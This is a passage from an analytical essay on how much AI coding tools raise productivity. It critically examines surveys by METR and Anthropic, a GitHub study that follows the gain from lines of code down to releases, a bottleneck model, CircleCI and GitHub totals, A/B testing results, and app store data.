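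METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. They know METR found that developers misjudged their speed, and METR weakly favors the explanation that they corrected for this error. They may also have overcorrected. Or their work may suit AI less well, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI would add a lot of value.

Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at each case:

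- Two had public work that METR could inspect. METR is confident that both overstated the gain, or at least that nothing so much more valuable was visible from outside.
- Two described what their agents could do in terms that METR found hard to believe.
- One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.
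- Two gave too little information to judge.

METR therefore couldn't confirm any of the seven. It warns that this review was informal and could reflect METR's own biases. The review also has little effect on the medians, since seven people are only 2% of the sample. METR considers averages as high as 1.4x to 2x plausible but thinks respondents might have given lower numbers after more thought.

### Anthropic's poll of its research staff

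Anthropic got a higher number when it polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet released. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, describes the poll. Anthropic ran it informally on its company Slack, and anyone who had used the model could choose to answer. Anthropic asked how much AI had accelerated their output over the past week, compared with having no access to a model. Respondents picked from eight options: 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x, and 20x or more. Anthropic told them a rough estimate was fine.

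None of the answer options is 4x, so an ordinary median of 130 answers could be 4x only if the middle two were 3x and 5x. The system cards for both models instead report a geometric mean of about 4x, which can easily fall between the options. Either way, the figure summarizes a wide spread of answers on a coarse scale, and the true middle could easily be 3x or 5x.

The question is about output on the team's core projects, meaning those staff would be doing with or without AI. This should exclude personal apps and other Cadillac tasks, so the question is closer to one about the old-task multiplier, and better than one about everything a person did last week. If staff counted only core projects and judged correctly, the model implies that their value multiplier was at least about 4x, which is at least twice METR's medians.

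Anthropic's researchers may really have gained that much more, since they had a stronger model than outsiders could use and work at a company that builds its routines around Claude. But the wording excludes new projects while allowing new tasks within old ones, so a researcher who now runs ten extra analyses for the same project could count all of them as output on core work. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, and so report something closer to the new-task multiplier. "Output" also has no defined unit, so one respondent might have counted experiments, another finished results, and a third the hours saved.

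Anthropic's earlier survey questions didn't define the unit of output either. The answer choices in its *Claude at Work Survey* included getting 20–40% "more done in the same time". According to a comment on the LessWrong post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company also asked 16 people about their productivity with Claude Opus 4.6, and their answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. The commenter divided 4x by that survey's mean, 2.52x, and concluded that the new model was 59% better for productivity. But the 4x was a geometric mean, while the 2.52x was an arithmetic mean, which is always at least as high for the same answers and is more sensitive to a single answer of 8x.

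Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its own poll figure, because many respondents may not have considered the details of the question and METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The Opus 4.7 system card adds that quick answers to such a question are unlikely to be reliable, partly because people often did different kinds of work when models were weaker. Anthropic finds the poll somewhat useful for following a trend but is very unsure about the number. It still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

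Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition. A company has a 4x multiplier if it would value keeping its AI tools as much as having every employee work four times as fast without them, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. By this definition, Redwood's low-confidence guess is about 1.55x, and it expects well-informed Anthropic staff would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. Redwood's guess is no better measured than the poll, but it is an estimate of a clearly defined quantity.

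Redwood also distinguishes making employees faster from hiring more of them. Four times as many employees would be less useful than the same employees working four times as fast, because a job can't always be divided among more people. METR's questions about replacement workers and about months roughly match this distinction, since the first is about extra people and the second is about extra time.

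Even if the 4x figure for individual researchers is correct, it doesn't mean that AI improves four times as fast. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It calculates that reaching 2x through productivity gains would require gains about ten times as large as those in the poll. Redwood is very skeptical of this figure and thinks about 5x would be enough, if that meant employees working five times as fast. The two organizations can't use the poll to settle their disagreement, partly because they don't agree on what its 4x measures.

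### Perceived and measured speed

According to METR, only one study has both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure. In that study, an early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 developers believed after finishing their tasks that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%. Their believed speed multiplier was therefore about 1.25x, and their measured one was 0.84x.

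*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes how one participant lost time while using AI. While the AI worked on a request, the developer would look at Facebook or X, and keep looking long after the AI had finished. This was less of a problem during the trial, when the developer was more careful. The developer also spent time repeatedly fixing the same small violations of coding style. This lost time is hard to notice because the AI's part of the job still feels fast.

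In a reply published by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, one of the study's authors noted that expert forecasters, like the developers, had been far too optimistic, even when they knew how much experience the developers had with AI. The author added that people who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it. This would lower the baseline, so a later trial would show a larger speedup even if the AI had not improved.

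This finding also matters for the model, because people can choose the most valuable tasks only if they know where AI helps, and these developers were wrong about whether it helped at all. When such mistakes are common, the value multiplier may not lie between the old-task and new-task multipliers.

The size of the error is hard to apply to 2026. The developers overestimated their multiplier by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84). If METR's survey respondents did the same, their median speed of 3x would really be about 2x. But the error can also be treated as a difference of 39 percentage points in time. A person working at 3x needs 33% of the original time, and adding 39 points makes this 72%, a multiplier of only 1.4x. The trial gives no reason to prefer either calculation, and both assume that people misjudge new tools as badly as they misjudged old ones.

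Today's developers are less likely than those in METR's original trial to be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The trial covered experienced developers on large projects they knew well, using tools from before agents came into wide use. Someone who watches an agent finish a two-day job in an hour has much better evidence of a speedup than someone who accepts a few suggestions in an editor. METR's repeat from August 2025 also suggests a speedup, though its estimates are imprecise and probably too low.

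Developers could still be wrong about the size of the speedup, perhaps by more than before. Work shared by several agents is hard to time, and developers also have to guess how long each task would have taken by hand. As they stop doing such tasks by hand, they have less recent experience to base that guess on.

The survey's figure for March 2025 shows why its answers are weak evidence on their own. Respondents recalled a value multiplier of 1.3x, which METR notes is close to what the trial's developers believed at the time, but those developers' measured speed was 0.84x. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so its 1.3x could still be right for them.

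Researchers can test a claim about speed by timing tasks, as METR did in its trial, at least while developers will still agree to work without AI. Timing can't test a claim that someone's work is worth twice as much, because that requires an independent measure of the work's value. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the employees themselves, since they may be less biased and often decide whether to pay for the tools. Their answers would still be opinions, although they might see more of the team's results.

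## The same developers measured from lines of code to releases

Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, while He and colleagues credit AI with about 46% more pull requests per developer at the company they studied. The two figures come from different people using different tools, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the unit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) partly address this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by applying six units to one large set of developers. When they add up the effects of three generations of AI tools, lines of code rise 17.3-fold, commits 2.8-fold and releases only 1.3-fold.

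### How the study matched developers

Demirer and colleagues tracked the activity of more than 100,000 developers in public GitHub projects and combined it with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. Autocomplete, the oldest kind of tool, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run programs while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, take an assigned task and return a pull request.

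Most of the start dates for Copilot came from Microsoft's records. For other companies' tools, the researchers inferred start dates from traces in public projects. For example, they dated a developer's adoption of Claude Code to their first commit of a CLAUDE.md file, which the tool reads for instructions.

They paired each adopter with a developer who had adopted none of the tools and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. Both had to be active at the time of adoption, because people often try a new tool just as a busy stretch of work begins. The partner's data come from one year earlier, because a developer with no visible sign of AI use in 2025 might well have been using it privately, which was less likely in 2024. The baseline for agents is therefore a developer in 2024, who may already have had autocomplete or a chatbot.

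The calculation is a difference-in-differences, with each person's change measured as a percentage of their own starting level. If an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 22 while the partner goes from 10 to 11, the adopter gained 120% and the partner 10%, so the estimated effect is +110%. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

### How 17.3x becomes 1.3x

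| Tool adopted | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | – |
| All three added together | 17.3x | 3.9x | 2.8x | 2.5x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| Docker (not an AI tool) | +183% | +68% | +23% | +22% | +4% | +12% |

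Lines include additions and deletions, and projects are the code repositories that a developer committed to in a week. Demirer and colleagues calculate each multiplier by adding the three percentages to the original 100%. For commits, the total is 100% + 36% + 109% + 34% = 279%, or 2.8x. Releases have no entry for autonomous agents because these agents can't publish releases themselves. Any extra releases that resulted from their work are included in the 20% for interactive agents, because the researchers could not divide a release between a person and an agent.

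The cumulative figures combine autocomplete estimates from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 with agent estimates from developers who started using agents in 2025. They add the two effects, but multiplying would make more sense if the 2025 group already used autocomplete, because the gains from agents would then come on top of it. Multiplying would give an increase in lines of about 49-fold (3.28 × 15.0), nearly three times the additive figure, but would barely change the increase in releases, from 1.31-fold to 1.33-fold.

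The columns also cover somewhat different people. A percentage change can't be calculated from a baseline of zero, so the releases column leaves out anyone whose projects had shipped nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. For interactive agents, the researchers analyzed about 121,000 adoptions for commits but only about 14,000 for releases. Comparing 2.8x with 1.3x therefore partly means comparing all adopters with the minority whose projects release often.

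Results also varied by tool. Claude Code users changed 981% more lines, opened 146% more pull requests and had 29% more releases. For GitHub's own interactive agent, the gains were 471%, 21% and 1%, the last indistinguishable from zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the tools differ this much or whether Claude Code attracted developers who would have gained more from any agent.

### Busy developers gained less

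Each percentage in the table averages the developers' individual percentages, so a developer who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes a hundred. Suppose the first goes from 1 to 2 and the second from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rose 11%, from 101 to 112.

The difference matters because the least active developers had by far the largest gains. Among users of interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. An appendix to the paper divides developers into tenths, separately for each unit. In the second-busiest tenth, lines rose by 14%, commits by 25%, pull requests by 26% and releases by 10%, so the multiplier was between 1.1x and 1.3x for every unit.

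In the busiest tenth, lines fell by 3% and releases by 1%. These numbers are less reliable because the researchers capped the most extreme changes before averaging, and the cap probably affected the busiest people most. When they left out the top and bottom tenths and weighted the others by the number of developers, interactive agents raised lines by 400% instead of 741%, and releases by 27% instead of 20%. The gap between lines and releases is still large, but much smaller than in the headline figures.

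Very large line counts also predate AI agents. Before subscribing to Copilot in 2022, developers in the autocomplete group changed an average of about 42,000 lines a week, with a median of about 2,200. Nobody types 42,000 lines a week, so much of that average must come from sources such as generated files and imported code. Because line counts can be this inflated even without agents, they are a poor basis for calculating a productivity multiplier for agents.

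### The same decline without AI

To check whether their results only reflected busy stretches of work, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. These were GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra collaboration features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers could detect new Docker users almost the same way as new Claude Code users, from the first commit to a particular file.

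Activity jumped after developers adopted GitHub Pro or Docker, then fell back. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro had no clear effect on commits, and Docker's effect was 23%. Some of that 23% may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat it as the most that good timing could have contributed to their results for agents. Subtracting it from the 109% gain in commits measured for agents leaves about 86%.

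The same subtraction reduces the gain in releases more sharply. Docker users had 12% more releases, so the 20% gain from interactive agents would shrink to about 8%. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that Docker itself had no effect on releases. It also has a wide margin of error because both estimates are imprecise.

The effects of Docker, the placebo, also shrink from lines of code to releases, much as autocomplete's do. Docker's effects are much smaller than those of agents at every stage, but its estimates for files, pull requests and releases are all higher than autocomplete's. The paper nevertheless describes the placebo effects as much smaller than those of AI tools at every stage. The decline from lines to releases doesn't require AI. People may add Docker when they set up a new project, which involves many new files and few releases. Or any burst of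 coding, with or without AI, may be limited by the same shortage of review time.

Demirer and colleagues also compare their autocomplete estimates with the randomized trials by Cui and colleagues, which tested the same tool at about the same time. They find the two consistent in overall size, and their 11% gain in pull requests falls within the wide interval from the trials. But in the trials, pull requests rose more (26%) than commits (14%), while Demirer and colleagues found the reverse. The trials therefore don't confirm that the gain shrinks from commits to pull requests, though they can't rule it out either, because they took place inside companies and their estimates are imprecise.

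### A model of bottlenecks

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which software passes through six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Output at the first stage depends only on the effort of writing code. Each later stage combines the previous stage's output with more effort, such as checking the code, fitting it together with other changes or deciding what to ship. AI can supply some of that effort or make a person's effort more productive.

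The paper writes each later stage as

output = [a × (output of the stage below)^r + (1 − a) × (effort at this stage)^r]^(1/r)

Here *a* sets how much the stage relies on what comes from below. The exponent *r* depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

With an elasticity near zero, extra code is of little use without more review.

Now suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

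[w × A^r + (1 − w)]^(1/r)

The weight *w* measures how much a stage's output responds to a small change in output from the stage below. If *w* is one half, 1% more output from the stage below produces about 0.5% more at the next stage. When the elasticity is below one, larger increases pass on a smaller fraction of their percentage gain.

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. With an illustrative weight of one half, doubling the output of the lower stage gives

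[½ × 2^(−3) + ½]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

so the next stage produces 21% more. An eightfold increase gives

[½ × 8^(−3) + ½]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

or 26% more. Going from twice as much code to eight times as much therefore adds only about five percentage points. As A grows without limit, the first term disappears and the result approaches (½)^(−1/3), which is also about 1.26. Even unlimited code could not raise the next stage's output by more than about 26%, because by then all of the constraint comes from effort at that stage.

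The gain shrinks at each stage. With the same weight and elasticity, doubling pull requests, which are two stages below releases, raises releases by about 9%. Doubling lines of code, five stages below, raises releases by less than 1%. In this model, a tool that modestly improves review or release work can therefore increase releases more than one that writes code very quickly.

### What the fitted model predicts

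The researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps directly only with writing lines. They took the 228% rise in lines as given and searched for the weight and elasticity that best reproduced the other five effects. The best fit had a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25. Running the formula with those values gives these gains:

| Stage | Predicted for autocomplete | Observed for autocomplete | Predicted for interactive agents | Observed for interactive agents |
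|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +54% | +51% | +58% | +187% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% | +32% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% | +20% | +65% |
| Projects | +13% | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The model fits the autocomplete results well, but it has two adjustable parameters and only five results to match. It also assumes the weight and the elasticity are the same at every stage, although turning lines into files is a very different job from deciding to publish a release. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and describe the exercise as suggestive, not as a measurement of how software production works.

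For interactive agents, the fitted model predicts that even an infinite number of lines would raise releases by only about 9%, but the observed gain was 20%. The researchers conclude that agents must also help at later stages, for example by organizing files and preparing pull requests. This explanation is reasonable because agents do those things. But it makes the model hard to refute with these data, since any gain above the prediction can be attributed to help at later stages.

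The doubts about autocomplete also apply to the estimate of 0.25. Docker, which doesn't write code, produced a similar decline, so an estimate fitted to this kind of decline may partly reflect how busy periods look on GitHub.

### Amdahl's law and where the saved time goes

The idea behind the model is older than AI. In computing, Amdahl's law states that speeding up one part of a job can only help as much as the remaining parts allow:

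overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ k]

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and *k* is how many times faster that part became. If coding takes half the total time and becomes instant, the whole job goes twice as fast. The same formula gives the earlier limit of 1.33x for a developer who spends a quarter of the day coding.

The economist Charles Jones derived a limit of the same form for a whole economy. Fully automating tasks that account for a share *s* of spending can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). Demirer and colleagues show that their own limit matches Jones's when the elasticity is 0.5. With a weight of one half, the limit is 2x at that elasticity, 1.26x at their estimate of 0.25, and 8x at 0.75. A modest error in the elasticity would therefore greatly change the maximum gain from automation.

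Amdahl's law also assumes that people can use the hours they save to do more of the whole job, while the formula used to fit the model keeps effort at every later stage fixed. Suppose a developer writes code for four hours a day and reviews it for four, and neither is any use without the other. If AI makes writing instant and the developer still reviews for four hours, output stays the same. If the developer reviews for eight hours instead, output doubles, as Amdahl's law predicts.

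Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would reallocate their effort, and say they held the allocation fixed because the full problem has no simple solution. The 26% limit is therefore best read as the limit when nobody moves to the bottleneck. A company could exceed it by retraining its programmers as reviewers, or by giving the review to AI, as the company studied by He and colleagues largely did.

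### Other reasons for the decline

A shortage of human effort would produce the pattern in the data, but so would several other things. Inflated line counts are the easiest to test. Wordier code could explain much of the drop from 17.3x for lines to 3.9x for files, but not the drop from 2.5x for pull requests to 1.3x for releases, so the study rules out verbosity as the whole explanation. The paper adds that verbosity can't affect autocomplete, since developers accept or reject each suggestion, but this is less convincing because developers can accept wordy suggestions.

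Developers might also divide the same work into more commits or pull requests. Demirer and colleagues point out that this would raise those counts, making the drop from lines look smaller. It would also make the drop from commits to releases look larger. They found that lines per commit did not fall after adoption, which is some evidence against splitting. But wordier code could hide some splitting, as it could at He and colleagues' company.

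Release counts are harder to interpret because a team may publish a new version every month no matter how much code it has written. If AI doubled the work in each version, the number of releases would stay the same. The cumulative figures imply about 1.9 times as many pull requests per release as before (2.48 ÷ 1.31). Those extra pull requests could be padding, or features and repairs that users wanted. The study doesn't measure what a release contains, so its data can't show whether releases rose less than pull requests because of a bottleneck or because each release contained more.

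The way the researchers counted releases makes this worse. For each week, they took the projects a developer had committed to in the past twelve weeks and counted how many had published at least one release. A project that goes from one release a week to five still counts once. The count also includes releases by other people. If one member of a fifty-person team adopts an agent and triples their output, the team's release schedule may not change. Both features of the count would make AI's effect look too small.

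There is also an upward bias, because someone who uses AI to contribute to more projects is credited with more releases even if none of those projects ships more often. Interactive agents raised the number of projects that developers worked on in a week by 26%, so this could account for much of the 20% gain in releases.

Some projects also had not had time to respond. Most of the other counts jumped when people adopted an agent, but releases rose gradually over the 30 weeks. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the delay between writing code and shipping it. A project that publishes once or twice a year would hardly show up in that time, and most such projects are missing from the releases column anyway.

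Human bottlenecks are still a likely part of the explanation. At He and colleagues' company, the load on each reviewer doubled as pull requests increased, and Chen and Stratton found that review held back firms that used agents. But both findings come from outside this study, which firmly establishes the decline from lines to releases but not the reason for it. In the paper's app store data, new apps multiplied but their total use did not, which suggests that fuller or more frequent releases had not yet brought in more users.

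### Public code and early agents

The study covers only public projects. The researchers used GitHub's internal data for November 2025 to check their method and found that it identified 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent. The rest had used it only in private projects. Among those it identified, about 73% of agent use was public. The results therefore give a fair picture of those developers but may not describe employees who work on a company's private code, where managers set deadlines and colleagues must approve each change.

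Matching can't fully correct for developers choosing their own tools. The researchers paired developers by their number of commits, but before adoption the median Codex user changed about 1,200 lines a week, while the median developer they were matched with changed about 300. The two groups' activity followed similar trends in the weeks before adoption, which is reassuring, but adopters may still have been about to start a large project.

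The developer-level results barely measure quality. A release that breaks users' programs counts the same as one that fixes them, and a commit that corrects an agent's earlier mistake counts the same as any other commit.

The results also describe tools that are now old, since the latest adopters in the study started in December 2025 and the data end in early 2026. Among the first users of Claude Code, the effect on commits fell and then leveled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise more to the better model than to practice, because early users of autocomplete, which kept the same model, showed no such increase. Today's agents can also do more of the review and release work that the study assumes people do, so the gap between lines of code and releases may have narrowed.

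### Builds that stay off the main branch

CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, also has data from inside companies. It calls each automated run a workflow and measures throughput as the number of workflows a day. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), which covers more than 28 million workflows, reports that average throughput rose 59% from September 2024 to September 2025. Articles about AI and coding often quote this figure.

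| Teams | All branches | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +4% | +15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile | +47% | +49% | +1% |
| 95th percentile | +97% | +85% | +26% |

Engineers prepare changes on feature branches, then merge them into the main branch, the shared version that usually leads to a release. For the median team, activity rose on feature branches and fell on the main branch. CircleCI concludes that most teams can't review and test AI-generated code fast enough to ship it. About 29% of workflows on the main branch failed, the highest failure rate in more than five years, which fits that explanation.

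The 59% is far from typical because a few very large users dominate the average. One organization ran about 136,000 workflows a day, roughly 13% of all workflows in the data. By a rough calculation, leaving it out would reduce the average increase from 59% to about 38%. In *More code, less delivery*, Bowley made a similar objection about that organization and also pointed out that the top 5% of teams, which CircleCI presents as the ones that benefit from AI, had an average workflow duration of six seconds. A serious program is hard to compile and test in that time, so some of those workflows may do very little.

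A workflow is also a doubtful unit of output. An agent that fails a test, changes two lines and tries again has run two workflows for one change. On the main branch, a team that merges several changes at once may run fewer workflows while shipping the same amount. The −7% could therefore reflect a change in how teams merge as well as a bottleneck.

CircleCI also appears to compare each year's median team with the next year's, rather than follow the same teams over time. If many small new projects joined, perhaps because AI made them easy to start, the median could fall without any existing team slowing down. The report has no data on which teams used AI, and CircleCI sells a product meant to relieve the bottleneck the report describes. Bowley still finds the main result about integration credible.

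According to CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery report* (2026), the median team was still running about 1.7 workflows a day on its main branch in the second quarter of 2026, while activity on feature branches had risen 7.7% in a year. The 95th percentile had reached 15.6 a day on the main branch. The report treats workflows per day as the amount of code that teams ship, which is a large assumption because a workflow on the main branch can test one changed line or ten thousand.

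### Counting all of GitHub

Totals for all of GitHub avoid the problem of choosing which developers to study. The best-known figure, cited in Anthropic's essay, is a 14-fold rise in commits, from 1 billion in 2025 to a rate of 275 million a week. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes the same numbers from an April 2026 post by GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle.

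The 1 billion is probably not a count of all commits. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses the same number for both commits and pushes, but a push sends work to GitHub and can contain many commits. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, used GitHub's data in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026) and counted close to 5 billion commits for 2025. If the figure of 275 million a week counts commits the same way, the increase is about 2.9x rather than 14x.

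A narrower count, of public commits, also suggests growth well below 14x, though over a shorter period. Public commits rose from 27.7 million in the last week of September 2025 to 57.8 million in a week of March 2026, or 2.1x in less than six months, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026). Commits labeled as Claude Code's grew from 180,000 to 2.6 million, about 8% of the total increase. Many developers commit AI's work under their own names, so AI's contribution is probably much larger, but it can't be measured from public commits.

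In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* reported that commits on GitHub had grown sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month. That implies about 1.2 billion a month a year earlier, which is more than GitHub had reported for all of 2025. The definition must have changed, so dividing a new figure by an old one gives a meaningless multiplier.

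Merged pull requests had grown fourfold over the same year, so the gain was again smaller for the larger unit. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) gives a total of 1.3 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported an average of 43.2 million a month, or about 520 million a year. If the two reports counted the same way, the annual total rose about 2.5-fold. The fourfold figure probably compares recent months with the same months a year earlier, and growth was fastest toward the end of the year. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September.

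None of these totals is a productivity multiplier, because none is divided by an input. GitHub was gaining a new developer every second in 2025, or more than 30 million a year, on top of about 180 million existing ones, so some of the growth comes from more people, including many who could not have written a program before AI. Demirer and colleagues' count of public projects has the same limitation. In that count, merged pull requests and new projects both rose above their earlier trends from the start of 2025. Pull requests rose more, as expected from their results for individual developers.

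## Features, users and profit

A release may contain nothing that users would notice, so some executives ask about features instead. In May 2026, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the company's growing use of Claude Code with, for example, "25% more useful consumer features", according to Fortune (2026). To make that connection, Uber would have to count its features, decide which were useful and estimate how many it would have built without AI.

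### Features have no fixed size

A feature is something a program does for its users, from a new button to a whole payment system. Teams decide where one feature ends and the next begins. A team that adds payments to an app could call that one feature, or count cards, refunds, receipts and saved addresses as four. No tool records these boundaries the way Git records commits, so the count comes from whatever list the team used to plan its work. If the team starts dividing its plans more finely after it adopts AI, its multiplier rises even if users get nothing extra.

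Many teams try to account for the size of tasks by scoring each one for expected effort, but AI can change what a score means. One interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said the team still planned in two-week periods but got much more done in each, and that "a three-task is a lot bigger now." A team like this could complete 30 points every two weeks both before and after adopting AI, so its multiplier in points would be 1x even if its users were getting twice as many features.

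Features of the same size can also differ in value. Shore points out that fixing bugs twice as fast benefits a business less than doubling the rate of new features that help it compete.

### Most tested ideas did not help

The best evidence that many features do nothing for users comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version of its product to randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse.

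Microsoft considered adding three shopping offers to the home page of MSN, its web portal. The advertising team expected them to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a 12-day test on 5% of US users, the click rate and the number of page views each fell by 0.35%. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected advertising revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea. Without the test, it would have launched the offers and counted them as one more finished feature.

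The one-third figures are rough estimates by a team whose testing platform had run 54 experiments in three years. Groups at Microsoft also tended to test the ideas they were less sure about, which would lower the success rate. Kohavi and colleagues suspect this bias is smaller than most people think, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded.

Other companies report even lower success rates. According to a list published by O'Reilly, nine out of ten ideas fail at Netflix and Booking.com, and as many as 96.1% fail at Google. The Netflix figure appears to come from a 2007 book that Kohavi and colleagues also cite, and it reflects the company's belief about its ideas rather than a count of test results. O'Reilly cautions that these companies test only a tiny fraction of their ideas, probably those that suit experiments, such as changes to a page's design.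 A feature can also be worth building even if it doesn't improve the chosen measure, for instance because the law requires it.

Companies can't easily solve the problem by counting only the features that look useful. Kohavi's team offered a polo shirt to anyone at Microsoft who could predict the results of six out of eight A/B tests. More than 200 people tried and nobody won. They got 2.3 right on average, slightly fewer than they would have by choosing at random among the three possible answers.

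Suppose a team launches nine features a year without testing them. Three raise revenue by 2% each, three do nothing and three lower it by 1.5% each, so the year's work adds about 1.5%. If AI doubles the number of features and the mix stays the same, the gain doubles to 3%. If the team instead tests the original nine and launches only the three that raise revenue, it gains 6%, four times the original gain, with a third as many features.

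AI could make this kind of testing faster. If a trial version takes a day to build instead of a month, a company can try many more ideas and abandon the failures early. An intern at Amazon built the first version of a search feature based on customers' behavior, and the feature eventually helped raise the company's revenue by 3%. A count of launched features would miss much of the benefit of finding more ideas like that, because the company might launch better features without launching more of them.

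### More apps, but no more use

App stores show how much new software reaches the public and give some idea of how much people use it. Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps on four stores each month. For three of the stores, they also measured the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, using ratings for Apple's App Store and downloads for Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions.

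| Store | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps | Share with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | from 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) to about 100,000 (April 2026) | roughly flat | from 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
| Google Play | from 42,000 (January 2025) to about 60,000 (2026) | roughly flat | smaller rise (under 100 downloads) |
| Chrome Web Store | from 5,000 (2023) to about 13,000 (2026) | falling, as it was before | from 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |
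| SourceForge | little change | no data | no data |

According to the paper's introduction, use did not rise on any of the four stores. But the researchers had no usage data for SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, so the finding covers only the other three.

Measured growth in new apps depends on the baseline. Google Play's latest monthly count is 1.4 times that of January 2025 but half that of mid-2020, when developers were releasing more than 120,000 apps a month. On the Chrome store, the rise began in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, though autocomplete may have contributed.

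Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why use stayed flat. The additional apps may be weak, because AI makes an app easier to write and publish, but its developer still has to test it, polish it and learn what people want. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but harder to find, since people's attention and the top places in search results don't increase with the number of apps. The data fit both explanations. If discovery is the problem, developers may have become much more productive without any increase in use.

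The new apps may have helped people find software that suits them better, even though a growing share of apps reached almost nobody. The researchers also take that growing share as evidence that the new apps did not help, but this conclusion is too strong. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if launches doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month, the number of apps that reached ten ratings rose from 10,500 to 14,000. This is a rough calculation because the shares and the launch counts come from somewhat different months. Some of the extra apps may have drawn users away from less suitable ones, which would leave total use flat but users better off.

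The usage data cover barely a year of coding agents, and they include only new apps. If AI helped a company improve an app that millions of people already use, neither the number of new apps nor their early use would change. Ratings and downloads are also crude measures of an app's value, especially when the app is free.

The study also leaves out enterprise software and the programs that companies write for themselves. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, about 32% said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Programs like these never appear in an app store. They may save their owners money, but software vendors lose sales, so the industry's revenue could fall even as businesses get more of the software they want.

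### Looking for AI in revenue and profit

Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams on a leaderboard by how much they used AI. In *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that the company had since quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools and reduced its cost per token. The article has no new evidence about features or revenue, and Uber's chief technology officer did not say whether the company was using more or less computing.

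A lower cost per token doesn't make a feature cheaper if the feature uses enough extra tokens to offset the saving. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in a year while companies' token use grew by 450%. If so, spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5).

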